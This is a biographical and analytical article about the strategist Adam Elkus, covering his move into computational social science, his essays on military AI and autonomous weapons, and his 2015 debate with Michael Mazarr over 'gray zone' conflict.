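# Adam Elkus: strategic studies writer and computational social scientist

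## Education, doctoral study and the New America fellowship

Adam Elkus is a writer on strategy and technology who trained in security studies and moved into computational social science in 2013. Elkus wrote a column for the military affairs website War on the Rocks, contributed to Slate and Foreign Policy, and held a cybersecurity fellowship at New America, a Washington think tank. Much of this work concerns how people, organisations and machines make decisions when facing an opponent.

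Elkus started in strategic studies, the study of how states and armed groups use or threaten force for political ends. Scholars in the field work mostly from history and verbal argument. A typical exercise is to assess whether the violence a war plan calls for suits the available resources and the political aim. In *Beyond Strategy as a Means to an End*, Elkus (2014) accepted that exercise as a rule of thumb but thought it neglected features of strategy that come from the nature of strategic problems. His second field, computational social science, is the study of social behaviour using computer models, simulations and large datasets.

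### Degrees and early writing

Elkus grew up in Southern California. They began college on the East Coast but transferred to a California school within the first year, as they recounted in Ribbonfarm's *The Strategy of No Strategy* (2017). They earned a BA in Diplomacy and World Affairs from Occidental College in Los Angeles, then an MA in Security Studies from Georgetown University with a concentration in military operations. The published biographies don't include graduation years. Elkus also said they taught themselves a good deal of military history in the library during the BA.

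Elkus credited John P. Sullivan of the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, a frequent co-author, more than any other mentor. In *#Monday Musings*, an interview from October 2015, Elkus said that Sullivan had taught them to write for policy audiences and had shown that thinking about conflict takes a community of different minds rather than one mastermind.

Two undated biographies cover Elkus's early posts. openDemocracy's *Adam Elkus* lists Elkus as associate editor of Red Team Journal, a publication on red-teaming, the practice of playing the adversary to find weak points in a plan. OODA Loop's *Adam Elkus* lists them as an editor at the journal and a technology research analyst at Crucial Point LLC, a job that still appeared in biographies from 2015 and 2016.

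Elkus was also writing for Small Wars Journal, an online magazine about insurgency and other irregular conflict. Its author page, *Adam Elkus*, lists nine articles, eight of them published between 31 August 2011 and 13 February 2012. Their titles include "Barbarization and Narcocultura", "Covert Operations and Policy" and "The Strategic Challenge of Riots". The ninth appeared more than two years later, after Elkus had changed fields.

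### From American University to George Mason

The OODA Loop biography describes Elkus as a PhD student in American University's School of International Service. Later biographies name George Mason University in Virginia instead. The earliest dated one appears with *Hot Models, Hard Questions* (Elkus, 2013), the article with which War on the Rocks introduced him as a new columnist on 24 September 2013.

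Elkus explained the change in *Towards Computational Strategy (Part I)*, an undated post on the blog Zenpundit written during the first semester at George Mason. Elkus wrote that a friend, Aaron Frank, had talked them into switching after two semesters of graduate coursework in International Relations. That first semester at George Mason was almost certainly autumn 2013, because Elkus mentions winter preparation for spring classes and complains of damage from sequestration, the automatic federal budget cuts that took effect in March 2013.

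The post also describes Elkus's longer-standing difficulty in finding somewhere to study strategy. In Elkus's view, International Relations scholars mostly lost interest once a war began, and military historians were turning away from battles and tactics. Game theorists, business strategists and military strategists each had their own account of strategy and seldom read one another's work. Elkus had hoped to teach at a military institution or work in military research, but the cuts were affecting many of the places they wanted to work. For a while they dropped strategy as a research subject and considered risk and complexity instead. They returned to it because they had already spent seven years on war and strategy, and because they thought code and mathematics were only languages, of little use to someone who has not decided what to say.

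The coursework was basic, as Elkus acknowledged. They had started with no programming experience and learned to build models in Python, NetLogo and Java. They were working on three models, which covered military mobilisation, strategic learning and how well alliances perform. Elkus called them crude, planned to publish the alliance model, and was undecided about posting the others on the code-sharing site GitHub. A commenter using the name seydlitz89 doubted the whole plan, asking what "computational strategy" would be and who would use it. Economics had already taken this approach, and seydlitz89 did not think strategy should do the same.

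### How a multi-agent model works

In computing, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. A multi-agent model, which social scientists also call an agent-based model, is a simulation in which many agents follow their own rules while the modeller observes the overall outcome. The publication list of George Mason's Center for Social Complexity includes a well-known example, a 2002 agent-based paper on how the Kayenta Anasazi population grew and collapsed in Long House Valley, in what is now Arizona.

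Elkus used a smaller example in War on the Rocks, the El Farol bar problem. A popular bar in Santa Fe gets crowded on Thursdays, when there is live music. Everyone wants to go, but each person stays home if they expect too many others. Each predicts attendance from past Thursdays, and the modeller can change how many weeks people remember and how many prediction methods they have. Elkus argued that anyone who forecasts a political event already has a model in mind, but writing the model out lets other people test it.

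New America's profile lists Elkus's research interest as "computational modeling of adversarial decision behavior with multi-agent system models". The agents in such models are opponents. The following example is invented for illustration and is not Elkus's own model.

In this example, there are two rivals, a challenger and a defender. In each round the challenger makes a provocation of some size and gains that many points if the defender lets it pass. If the provocation is larger than the defender's retaliation threshold, which the challenger cannot see, the defender retaliates and the challenger loses 10 points instead. The challenger starts with a provocation of 2 and adds 2 each time the defender lets one pass. After the first retaliation, it lowers the provocation by 2 and holds it there, lowering it by another 2 each time the defender retaliates again.

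In the first run, the defender's threshold is always 6. In the second, it starts at 6, falls by 1 after every provocation the defender lets pass, and returns to 6 after a retaliation.

| Round | Run 1: provocation | Run 1: points | Run 2: provocation | Run 2: threshold | Run 2: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +2 | 2 | 6 | +2 |
| 2 | 4 | +4 | 4 | 5 | +4 |
| 3 | 6 | +6 | 6 | 4 | −10 |
| 4 | 8 | −10 | 4 | 6 | +4 |
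| 5 | 6 | +6 | 4 | 5 | +4 |
| 6 | 6 | +6 | 4 | 4 | +4 |
| 7 | 6 | +6 | 4 | 3 | −10 |
| 8 | 6 | +6 | 2 | 6 | +2 |
| 9 | 6 | +6 | 2 | 5 | +2 |
| 10 | 6 | +6 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Total | | 38 | | | 4 |

Against the fixed threshold, the challenger suffers one retaliation, finds the limit and stays exactly at it for the rest of the run. The same behaviour gains almost nothing against the impatient defender, who clashes with the challenger twice instead of once and over smaller provocations (6 and 4, compared with 8 in the first run). The challenger makes a provocation of 4 in both round 6 and round 7, but the defender retaliates only in round 7.

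Ten rounds with two agents can be worked out on paper, but hundreds of agents with different thresholds, some learning and some forming alliances, require a computer. The numbers here are invented, so the result is not evidence about any real conflict. The example does make explicit the assumption that the threshold stays fixed. Elkus (2015) questioned that assumption in *50 Shades of Gray*, writing that Pakistan had counted on staying below India's threshold while India grew more likely to retaliate.

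### Putting the two fields together

The ninth Small Wars Journal article, *FM 3-24, Social Science, and Security*, appeared on 20 May 2014. The US military had just updated FM 3-24, its field manual on counterinsurgency, and the writer Bing West had complained that it taught "war as sociology". Elkus (2014) found the complaint partly fair and asked when social scientists are useful to soldiers.

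Elkus answered that it depends on the task, and gave examples on both sides. Economists had contributed a great deal to the Second World War effort, and statistical search theory had helped to hunt submarines, but amphibious warfare had not required doctorates in political science. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict wrote a pioneering study of Japanese culture, yet the Human Terrain System, a more recent programme staffed with anthropologists, ran into trouble in Afghanistan even though it seemed to use the same kind of knowledge. Soldiers also have tacit knowledge, the things members of a community know how to do but cannot fully state as rules, and academics generally lack it. Elkus cited the game theorist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, whose models draw on extensive interviews with practitioners. Elkus thought the models would do much worse without those interviews.

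Elkus proposed more joint projects and less striving after "policy relevance", because a journal article, however relevant, will lose to a think-tank memo written to order. His model was Sullivan's work with the University of Southern California, where researchers used game theory and multi-agent simulation to plan police deployments and in return got a place to test their theory. Elkus also acknowledged that secrecy in such work makes it hard for other scholars to repeat a result, and that academics can do real harm, citing the political scientist Samuel Huntington's part in the Strategic Hamlet program in Vietnam.

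One objection in the article applies to Elkus's own new field. Marc Sageman, a researcher who had consulted on national security, had written that agent-based modelling and similar tools flourished for a few years and then "failed to deliver on their promise", while the government neglected to collect detailed data. Elkus quoted this at length and said only that it deserved attention. In the comments below the article, they conceded that much open data on war is very poor and that merging datasets makes it worse. They still thought agent-based models could capture fine-grained interaction that older methods miss, and mentioned a model of insurgency by Joshua Epstein, whom they called the founder of their PhD programme. This does not really answer Sageman's objection, because a finer-grained model needs more data to check it against.

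Elkus (2015) made his fullest case for the method in *Strategic Theory and the Logic of Computational Modeling*, published that autumn in the strategy periodical *Infinity Journal*. He first criticised the alternatives. Verbal theories can leave their assumptions unstated, and a careless author can shape a case study to fit the story they want. Statistical studies tend to treat strategies as exclusive options, such as airpower or landpower. Mathematical models of choice prove what follows from their premises, but they also reduce strategy to choosing from a list of options. Most strategic theorists see strategy as a process that connects goals to behaviour, and a computer program can represent a process step by step.

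The political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen had explained military innovation as a struggle between factions inside an army. Elkus suggested that a programmer could simulate this by making each faction an object with its own ranks and promotion prospects, then letting the factions compete while rival armies also changed. He preferred Lisp, a programming language long popular in artificial intelligence, for representing plans and beliefs because it handles concepts as easily as numbers. If a simulated campaign planner did something absurd, the researcher could trace the error to a bad assumption in the theory.

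This is a reasonable answer to seydlitz89's question, since it identifies the theorist as the user and finding holes in theories as the purpose. But the article offers designs and no working model. It also argues that prediction should not be the only test of a model, since a model can also be used to explain, suggest analogies or expose assumptions. That is true, but the article doesn't explain how to tell a good model of Rosen's theory from a bad one.

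Elkus came closer to a working example in *Computational Approaches to Strategic Reasoning*, a three-page conference paper for the US Naval War College that is undated but has references from 2015. The paper uses DEFCON, a commercial computer game about nuclear war. Players place ground units and fleets without seeing the other side's, then move from surveillance through rising levels of combat, and every game ends in total nuclear exchange. Programmers can write automated players and set them against each other. Elkus concluded that every decision-maker, "from slime molds to states", has limited time and must balance long-term goals against the need to react to surprises. The paper reports no scores or code, and one could reach its conclusion without playing a match. That conclusion fits the answer Elkus gave when *#Monday Musings* asked which book best explains strategy. Elkus chose David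 McFarland and Tom Bösser's *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots*, which is not about war.

### The fellowship

By 2015 Elkus was also writing about military AI for War on the Rocks, and he pursued the same interest in the fellowship. On 17 June 2015 New America's *CYBERSECURITY FELLOWS ANNOUNCED* (2015) introduced the first 16 members of a yearlong programme meant to bring new voices into cybersecurity policy. Each fellow was to write a policy paper on one big idea, and Elkus's topic was "Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity". By May 2016 the group had grown to 24, according to New America's *The 2015-16 Cybersecurity Fellows* (2016). Bate (2018), in *New America Cybersecurity Fellowship*, described the programme as non-resident, so Elkus could combine it with his doctorate and his job at Crucial Point.

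Elkus stayed for a second year. New America's *2016-2017 Cybersecurity Fellows* lists the new topic as "Cybersecurity for Multi-Agent Systems in the Internet of Things", where the Internet of Things means everyday devices connected to the internet. It also lists Elkus as still a PhD student at George Mason. None of these biographies mentions a completed doctorate, and it remains unclear whether Elkus finished it.

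## War on the Rocks articles on military AI, 2014–2015

Elkus began writing about artificial intelligence for War on the Rocks during the first year at George Mason. One article appeared in March 2014, and another, on autonomous weapons, in May 2015. Both have the same author biography, which describes Elkus as a PhD student in computational social science at the university. Both also rely on a concept from Elkus's coursework, the agent, which is the basic unit of the multi-agent models Elkus was learning to build.

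### AI without robots

In early 2014, defence writers were arguing mostly about robots and whether it was moral or legal to let them kill. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Elkus (2014) complained that much of this debate drew on popular culture's picture of what AI could become and overlooked how people were already using it.

The article's subtitle, "War's New Grammar", alludes to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* (1832) is a central text of strategic studies. Clausewitz wrote that war has its own grammar but not its own logic. The grammar is how fighting works, such as how far an army can march before it needs supplies or why it is hard to cross a river under fire. The logic is the purpose of the fighting, which comes from politics. Elkus never explains the allusion, but if the subtitle is read this way, it implies only that computation changes how armed forces fight,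 while politics still determines why they fight.

Elkus divided AI research into two traditions. Researchers in Strong AI try to reproduce human-like thought, while those in Weak AI only try to make computers do tasks that people can do. Most researchers, and the companies paying them, were pursuing Weak AI. An engineer who wants to catch junk email could study how the brain recognises it, or use a simple learning algorithm that works nothing like a brain. Elkus quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that asking whether machines can think was about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim.

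The definition of an agent came from the standard AI textbook by Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell, whose views on AI Elkus later criticised in Slate. By that definition, an agent chooses the best available action according to some measure of performance. A robot is an agent with a body, but an agent needs a body only if its goal involves physical contact with the world, and most goals don't. For example, Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, can find a burger restaurant without a body.

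As a military equivalent, Elkus cited the "robot general" imagined by Anthony Cruz, an army officer. Cruz's program would sift raw intelligence, monitor surveillance feeds and make recommendations to a commander. It could also direct a swarm of drones too large for one person to control. The article is weak here because Elkus had objected to writers who discussed what AI could be, yet his only military examples were Cruz's proposals, and all the working examples were civilian.

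Elkus was more convincing about what could go wrong. He asked whether the human or the machine would be the autonomous one if an officer approved a strike on the advice of a program whose reasoning they couldn't follow. The question also complicates Clausewitz's distinction, because a program that selects which options a commander sees has some influence over what the war is for. The security researcher Fiona Higgins had argued that some robots learn from their surroundings, so an adversary who controlled those surroundings could teach them the behaviour it wanted without hacking them.

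Elkus also discussed problems that arise when several agents work together. He described a Pentagon system whose subprograms, perhaps written for different services, each maximise their own performance and make the whole system perform worse. The robotics researcher Lynne Parker had pointed out that accepted ways of training one robot fail with teams. Elkus named the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which agent's actions produced a shared result. If ten drones search a valley and one finds a missile launcher, rewarding only that drone teaches the other nine nothing, although they usefully ruled out the rest of the valley. Rewarding all ten equally would reinforce the behaviour of even a drone that flew in circles. Elkus found no discussion of such problems in writing on future warfare, and wanted strategists to read the computing pioneer Alan Turing as well as Clausewitz.

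AI methods that work for filtering spam may not work for advising generals. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argued that commercial AI benefits from institutional conditions that war may not supply. A spam filter processes millions of messages, and its users keep marking which ones are junk. A program advising on a campaign would have few past campaigns to learn from and an enemy trying to mislead it. Elkus had recognized that the enemy would be a problem, but not how much this might limit Cruz's idea.

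### Hipple's argument that the debate was over

The 2015 article came out of a public dispute over lethal autonomous weapons. In mid-April that year, 90 countries met in Geneva to discuss them, and more than 50 non-governmental organisations called for a pre-emptive ban, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Morality of Robotic War* (2015). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition coordinated by Human Rights Watch (2015), had been pressing for a ban since April 2013.

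Matthew Hipple, a US naval officer, answered the campaigners in a War on the Rocks article. According to Elkus, Hipple argued that they had already lost, because military necessity would win out and autonomous weapons already existed. *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, a bibliography from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, dates Hipple's article to 29 April 2015 and Elkus's reply to 4 May.

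Hipple restated the position in *Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2017). The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention. Hipple argued that war dogs, which armies have used since at least 600 BC, fit this definition. A radar-guided glide bomb from 1944 also fits it. Modern missiles that home on heat or radio signals are worse at distinguishing targets than the systems the campaigners feared.

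CNAS's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) supports the factual claim, reporting that at least 30 countries had deployed defensive systems with human-supervised autonomy. But the existence of such weapons doesn't show that states should build more capable ones. The dogs are also an odd example to offer as reassurance, since Hipple conceded that their training is imperfect and that instinct can override it at critical moments.

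### From autonomy to agents

In War on the Rocks' *Secret Agent Man*, Elkus agreed that autonomy as the campaigners defined it had existed for a very long time, but did not think this ended the debate, because people were using the word for at least four things. A program might be called autonomous because it reasons about alternatives and picks one, or because it can act without human intervention. In biology, an autonomous system manages its interactions with the world well enough to stay alive. In popular use, an autonomous program carries out decisions without human intervention, which is hard to distinguish from the second meaning. Elkus remarked that a term this loose might cover anything from a thermostat to an advanced mobile robot, in which case nobody could hope to ban what it describes.

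Elkus then argued that a program's ability to run unattended reveals nothing about its intelligence. Plenty of short scripts run unattended on ordinary computers, and people call that automation. He also considered complexity a poor guide to danger. He thought a program with a fixed script might turn out worse than one that weighs alternatives against a goal. The scripted program never makes a choice its author didn't anticipate, but it may do something terrible in a situation the author never imagined. The other program may select an action its owner would have forbidden because that action best serves the goal.

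According to Elkus, people want a military machine to obey the laws of war, tell civilians from insurgents, and leave someone accountable when it fails. These are questions about delegation, which the word "agent" already implies. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone who delegates a task (the principal) has reason to regret trusting whoever carries it out (the agent). Officers face the same problem with subordinates, who must react to emergencies while keeping their orders in mind. Elkus also recalled Cold War arguments over decentralising nuclear forces, which made the forces more likely to survive an attack but raised the risk of accidental war. The article ends by comparing armed robots with frightened, excited 18- and 19-year-olds carrying rifles. In both cases, Elkus wrote, the main question is whether we can trust our agents to do the job with acceptable military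 and ethical consequences.

A thermostat measures the temperature and turns on the heating, and a heat-seeking missile detects a hot object and steers towards it. Both run a simple control loop, and both count as autonomous if the word means acting without human intervention. They differ greatly in what the owner has delegated. The owner lets the thermostat heat a house, where the worst ordinary mistake is a cold room or a large bill, but lets the missile choose which hot object to destroy, and nobody can reverse a wrong choice.

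Elkus also held that an agent's behaviour depends on its environment and task as well as its design. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an anti-ship missile mistakes one in every 1,000 civilian ships it examines for a target, and that each error is independent of the others. The chance of at least one wrong identification is about 0.5 per cent on a mission where it examines five civilian ships, and about 18 per cent in a busy strait where it examines 200. A commander could reasonably trust the software on the first mission but refuse to launch the same missile in the strait.

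Elkus and Hipple discussed weapon autonomy with Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, two prominent writers on the subject, in a podcast that New America's *Sea Control 92* (2015) announced on 31 August 2015. Scharre's *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015) had addressed the definition of autonomy in February, opening a War on the Rocks series on military robotics. In comments on CIMSEC's *Sea Control 92*, one listener objected that the speakers' two examples involved free-fire zones hundreds of miles wide, while modern battlefields mix civilian and military targets. Another wrote that all software has an error rate and that operators are seldom told what it is. Both comments fit Elkus's approach well and show how much a commander would need to know before "trust" meant anything.

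### The case for a ban

Three weeks before Elkus's article, the arms control researcher Mark Gubrud (2015) had proposed "autonomy without mystery" as a simpler way out of the confusion. Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if it completes an attack with no further human intervention, however simple or sophisticated its software. He thought the Pentagon's definition helped in the same way, by setting aside arguments about free will and specifying the actions that matter. A thermostat doesn't select and engage targets, so Elkus's complaint works against loose talk about autonomy but much less well against the definition available to governments.

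The word "select" was harder to interpret. The Pentagon classed its Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile as only semi-autonomous, a label for weapons that engage targets a human has selected. Yet the missile could search for an enemy fleet, pick out one ship and plan its approach while out of contact with any human. Gubrud pointed out that the rules did not say whether a human had to select a target by name, type, location or behaviour. The agent approach is useful here because it focuses on which parts of the job the human kept and which were given to the missile, whatever the weapon's label.

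Gubrud also answered arguments like Hipple's. Many existing missiles are autonomous in practice, and a treaty could acknowledge this and exempt them, much as a law might ban guns "except for antiques". Better still, negotiators could list permitted classes. Defences against incoming munitions could stay, under human supervision and with limits on their range. Weapons that hunt for targets on their own would be illegal. Where a machine performed most of the tasks in an attack, an accountable operator would have to take deliberate action before each one, and inspectors could verify this from an encrypted record. Gubrud cared more about agreeing on a limit before an arms race made that impossible than about exactly what the limit was.

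This is a stronger case than the common claim that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians, because engineers may improve the machines, but better sensors would not stop an arms race. In a New York Times essay that the Foreign Policy Research Institute also carried, Horowitz and Scharre accepted the common claim in some situations and found it less clear in others. In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*. They warned that such weapons would become cheap and spread like the Kalashnikov rifle, according to Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*.

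Elkus's question about trust does not cover this danger. Every government might have good reason to trust its own weapons, and all of them could still be less safe once everyone had built them. Elkus had described the same pattern in subprograms that each maximise their own score and ruin the system they belong to. Yet *Secret Agent Man* calls every question other than trust and acceptable cost secondary.

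The comparison with young soldiers also raises a problem of responsibility. A soldier who murders a prisoner can stand trial, as can the officer who ordered it, but a program can't. The blame has to pass to a commander, a programmer or a manufacturer, and each can say that the result was unforeseeable. The political scientist Heather Roff told Popular Science that "suddenly everything becomes an accident", because a war crime requires intention. Elkus listed accountability among the things people want but proposed no rule for assigning it. One could add a rule that whoever delegates the task is responsible for all of it, but calling a program an "agent" doesn't imply that rule.

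It also doesn't specify how much human control is enough. Elkus wrote that people "fetishize human interaction" with machines, and he was right that an operator's presence doesn't make a program safe. Gubrud agreed that people who merely approve a machine's choices aren't in control. But the campaigners wanted a person to make the decision to kill; they were not using human intervention to measure a machine's intelligence. In a 2016 review of the ethical debate, Horowitz treated human dignity as separate from whether the weapons work and whether anyone is accountable for them. Showing that a machine is reliable will not change the mind of someone who believes that no machine should decide to kill a person.

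On 11 November 2015, War on the Rocks published another Elkus article, *Man, the Machine, and War*, about Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work's "centaur" strategy of teaming humans with machines of varying autonomy. Work hoped the strategy would convince future opponents that challenging the United States would not be worthwhile.

### Military AI in 2026

Elkus's 2014 claim that military AI is about much more than robots has held up well. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a January article for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) described plans to put commercial large language models (programs that generate text), such as Grok, on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks. These models are at most agents without bodies, and putting them on the networks doesn't mean that they are planning campaigns, as Cruz's robot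 general would. The 2015 question about trust is still open. Scharre (2026) approved of the Pentagon's emphasis on speed and blamed slow adoption on bureaucracy, purchasing rules and military culture more than on ethical worries. But Scharre also wrote that the processes for ensuring that AI systems work properly "will need to catch up", and that troops deserve AI they can trust.

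## The argument over "gray zone" conflict, December 2015

In May 2015 Elkus had complained that people were using "autonomous" for at least four different things. That December Elkus made a similar complaint about "gray zone", a label for coercion too limited to provoke open war. General Joseph Votel, head of US Special Operations Command, had used the term before Congress in March. In *Posture Statement*, Votel (2015) described actors who pursue their objectives "while minimizing the scope and scale of actual fighting", so that outsiders can't be sure what kind of conflict they are watching or who is taking part. His example was Russia, which he accused of undermining neighbouring governments.

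Others soon applied the term more broadly. In *America's Not Ready for Today's Gray Wars* (Defense One, 2015), Eric Olson, a former special operations officer, wrote that it was hard to find a conflict outside the gray zone. His examples included Russia's annexation of Crimea, China's island-building in the South China Sea, Boko Haram's violence in Nigeria, and the Islamic State's control of territory in Syria and Iraq. He wanted the armed forces to recruit more people who knew foreign languages and cultures, and to give some civilians temporary ranks. Elkus attacked the idea in War on the Rocks on 15 December.

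### Limited war and compellence

Elkus objected that the examples had little in common. Vladimir Putin was keeping Russia's role in Ukraine deniable, while the factions in Syria and Iraq were fighting for survival and for control of major cities, and posting pictures of beheadings. A definition based on minimising combat could hardly cover both.

Elkus thought it was a worse mistake to invent a name for things already understood in strategic studies. Elkus described gray wars as a combination of two older ideas, limited war and compellence.

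In a limited war, at least one side limits its aims, its methods or the territory it attacks. Elkus cited Clausewitz's view that war without political limits almost never happens. The United States did not strike the Chinese mainland during the Korean War, and Britain mostly spared the Argentine mainland during the Falklands War. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States chose not to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Nobody calls these three wars gray, though all of them would qualify if minimising the scope and scale of combat were enough.

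Compellence is Thomas Schelling's term for making an opponent act by hurting them or threatening to. It differs from deterrence, which uses a threat to stop the opponent from acting. Bombing a country until it withdraws its troops from a province is compellence, and so is threatening to bomb it unless it does.

Elkus also argued that staying under an opponent's threshold for retaliation was nothing unusual. During the Cold War, Pakistan backed insurgents against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, relying on American protection and taking care not to provoke the Soviets into fighting Pakistan itself. It made a similar bet about India when it sponsored militants in Kashmir, and again in the 1999 Kargil War. There is also no fixed line between peace and war that a state can count on staying below. States have gone to war over another country's drug laws and over the safety of medical students abroad,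 Elkus wrote, apparently meaning the Opium Wars and the US invasion of Grenada.

American researchers had studied such methods for decades during the Cold War, and Elkus complained that much of their work was sitting unread in libraries. The Russians were still using Soviet research from the early 1960s on psychological and information operations.

Elkus's two ideas don't cover every case either. Limited war requires fighting, and compellence requires a victim who can stop the pain by giving in. When China builds an artificial island, nobody has to fight and the neighbours don't have to do anything. Salami-slicing fits better, though Elkus, who also listed it among the older terms, ranked it below compellence. Suppose a government values each of ten disputed reefs at 1 point and thinks a war would do it 4 points of harm. It would fight to stop a rival seizing all ten at once, but not to save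 one. The rival can therefore take all ten by seizing one at a time and waiting in between, because fighting over each reef would do the government more harm than losing it.

### Mazarr's reply

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, had just written a study of the gray zone for the US Army War College. He replied to Elkus on 22 December in *Struggle in the Gray Zone and World Order* (Mazarr, 2015). He agreed that people were using the concept in a muddled way and that much of what it described was old, "but only to a degree".

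Mazarr's main point was that governments plan a gray zone campaign as a whole. States have always used propaganda, sabotage and economic pressure, often with no overall design, but he thought current campaigns differed in their "coherence, intentionality, and urgency". The government coordinates its tools towards a specific and often ambitious goal, much as a general coordinates an offensive. It uses mostly non-military tools, tries to stay below the other side's threshold for escalation, and is willing to advance gradually.

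Mazarr's leading example was China. His longer study, *Mastering the Gray Zone*, described how Beijing was pouring millions of tons of sand and concrete onto submerged reefs while using propaganda, economic coercion and swarms of fishing boats. No single step amounted to war, but together they strengthened China's claim to the region.

This definition answers much of Elkus's first objection. It excludes terrorism and insurgency, so it doesn't cover the Islamic State or Boko Haram. It also excludes hybrid warfare, which combines conventional operations with irregular methods, as in Lebanon in 2006. Mazarr admitted that Ukraine was a borderline case because of the amount of violence there.

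He also offered an explanation for why such campaigns might be spreading. Nuclear weapons and economic interdependence had made major war unusually damaging, so states that wanted to change the international order were looking for less damaging methods. They also had new tools, including cyberattacks and the engineering needed to build islands.

Mazarr didn't think these strategies were especially clever. China's neighbours had noticed what it was doing, strengthened their forces in disputed areas and moved closer to Washington. He therefore put more weight on strengthening international rules and giving rising powers more say in them than on building American versions of the same tools.

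*Mastering the Gray Zone* counts even the diplomatic and economic strategies of Brazil, Turkey and India as restrained examples of the gray zone, which brings back the problem of a term that covers nearly everything. It is also odd to call a campaign urgent when its planners are willing to proceed gradually.

### Elkus's second article

On 30 December, War on the Rocks published Elkus's *Abandon All Hope, Ye Who Enter Here* (2015). Elkus acknowledged that Mazarr's version of the gray zone concept was more coherent than the others and at least set some boundaries. Elkus then asked whether the concept was new and whether it was useful. These are separate questions because an old concept can still be useful, as "siege" is to soldiers.

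To test whether gray zone conflict was new, Elkus reduced Mazarr's definition to four criteria: the campaign avoids triggering retaliation, relies on non-military or quasi-military tools, advances gradually, and integrates several lines of effort. Nazi Germany met all four in the 1930s. Hitler took territory in sudden moves, but he prepared for them with propaganda, subversion, military manoeuvres and economic pressure, while trying to stay below the point at which Britain and France would fight. Elkus thought the criteria also described much of Soviet strategy and the nineteenth-century "Great Game" between European empires. China had been contesting its border with India since the early 1960s, and both countries were building roads and settlements there to strengthen their claims.

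Schelling had also described the underlying method, which he called "rocking the boat". One side makes a situation steadily more dangerous until the other backs down to avoid a clash that neither wants.

In discussing the concept's usefulness, Elkus first questioned Mazarr's explanation that nuclear weapons pushed ambitious states into the gray zone by making open war too dangerous. Elkus suggested that nuclear weapons might make gray zone activity possible, since Russia could act in Ukraine because its arsenal protected it. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions about which states will use gray zone methods. States without nuclear weapons have plenty of reason to use them if the main cause is fear of war, while nuclear-armed states should be the boldest if it is the protection their arsenals provide.

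Elkus also denied that only revisionist states, those that want to change the international order, used these methods. The United States had used economic, political and military pressure to gradually undermine its opponents during the Cold War, and Britain and France had done similar things, even though all three were status quo powers. Moscow and Beijing believed they were under attack from American "information warfare" and saw their own actions as a response. Elkus thought neither government drew a firm ideological line between war and peace, so it made little sense to say they were operating between the two.

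The last objection was that naming a strategy can take the place of analyzing the goals behind it. A strategist has to predict and counter what the enemy does, "not necessarily to name and classify it". An opponent may use several strategies at once and drop one when it stops working, so an analyst who concentrates on the label may miss the next strategy.

### Which arguments hold up

Elkus is right that gray zone conflict is not new, although Mazarr had already conceded much of this. *Mastering the Gray Zone* says that states have used such approaches for centuries. But the same chapter describes "a new standard form of conflict", so Elkus was criticizing a claim that Mazarr did make.

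Mazarr has the stronger argument on whether an old pattern can deserve a name. In the reef example, a government that treats each seizure as a separate incident never fights, while one that recognises a campaign can weigh war against the loss of all ten reefs, and might also respond earlier with less drastic measures. Elkus's own 1930s example supports Mazarr, because Britain and France had good reason to recognise that pattern sooner.

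But recognising the pattern doesn't settle what to do. A war that loses the government 4 points would save 3 if the rival intends to stop after three reefs, and 10 if it wants all ten. The government therefore has to know the rival's goal, which the label doesn't identify. This is Elkus's strongest argument, though it shows only that the concept is insufficient.

Mazarr (2016) replied once more on 14 January, in *The Strange Debates of Strategy*. He said that the idea was "obviously" not new and that he had never meant to offer an original theory of war. He wanted to gather familiar ideas into a coherent picture that officials could use. He also admitted that Russia and China might simply be seizing opportunities as they arose, and called the case for deliberate campaigns "inconclusive". That is a significant concession, because intentionality was one of the three features supposed to distinguish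 these campaigns from ordinary rivalry.

### Reception and later use

Some military writers immediately sided with Elkus. Armstrong (2015), in *The Strange Words of Strategy*, called the first article a "must-read" and argued that strategists should build on older concepts before adopting new ones. A post on the blog of David Maxwell, a retired US Army colonel, quoted Elkus and agreed that limited war and compellence needed no reinventing. The post's writer had hoped "gray zone" would be useful, but since 1994 had kept a chart of 100 names for low-intensity conflict, including "Gray Area Phenomena".

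In February 2016 the historian Hal Brands defended a narrower version of the concept in *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute. He quoted Elkus, accepted the complaint that people had stretched the term too far, and adopted Mazarr's tighter definition because it made clear what did not count. Brands thought the basic approach was as old as war, but that cyberattacks and the internet had added something new. In a footnote he conceded that the United States had arguably used gray zone methods when it undermined governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. That supports Elkus's point about status quo powers, though Brands treated these cases as exceptions.

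Lukas Milevski, who teaches at Leiden University, criticized Elkus's argument in *When Does Gray Zone Confrontation End?* (2024). He thought the attack on the gray zone's novelty failed because the better gray zone theorists had never claimed it was new. He found the attack on the concept itself stronger but "rather superficial". Milevski judged the concept by whether it helps a strategist work out how to win.

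Milevski concluded that it doesn't. The word "zone" suggests a place with its own rules, the main one being not to escalate. A defender who follows that rule can slow an aggressor but can't force it to stop. To win, the defender has to either strengthen the international order, as Mazarr proposed, or escalate. Aggressors have trouble too. Russia could take territory from Ukraine piece by piece, but it could not wear away Ukraine's wish to join the West that way, and in 2022 it turned to full-scale invasion. This analysis goes well beyond Elkus's, but "superficial" seems harsh, because Elkus had already argued that Russia and China might not recognise the space that Western writers imagined, which is close to one of Milevski's main points.

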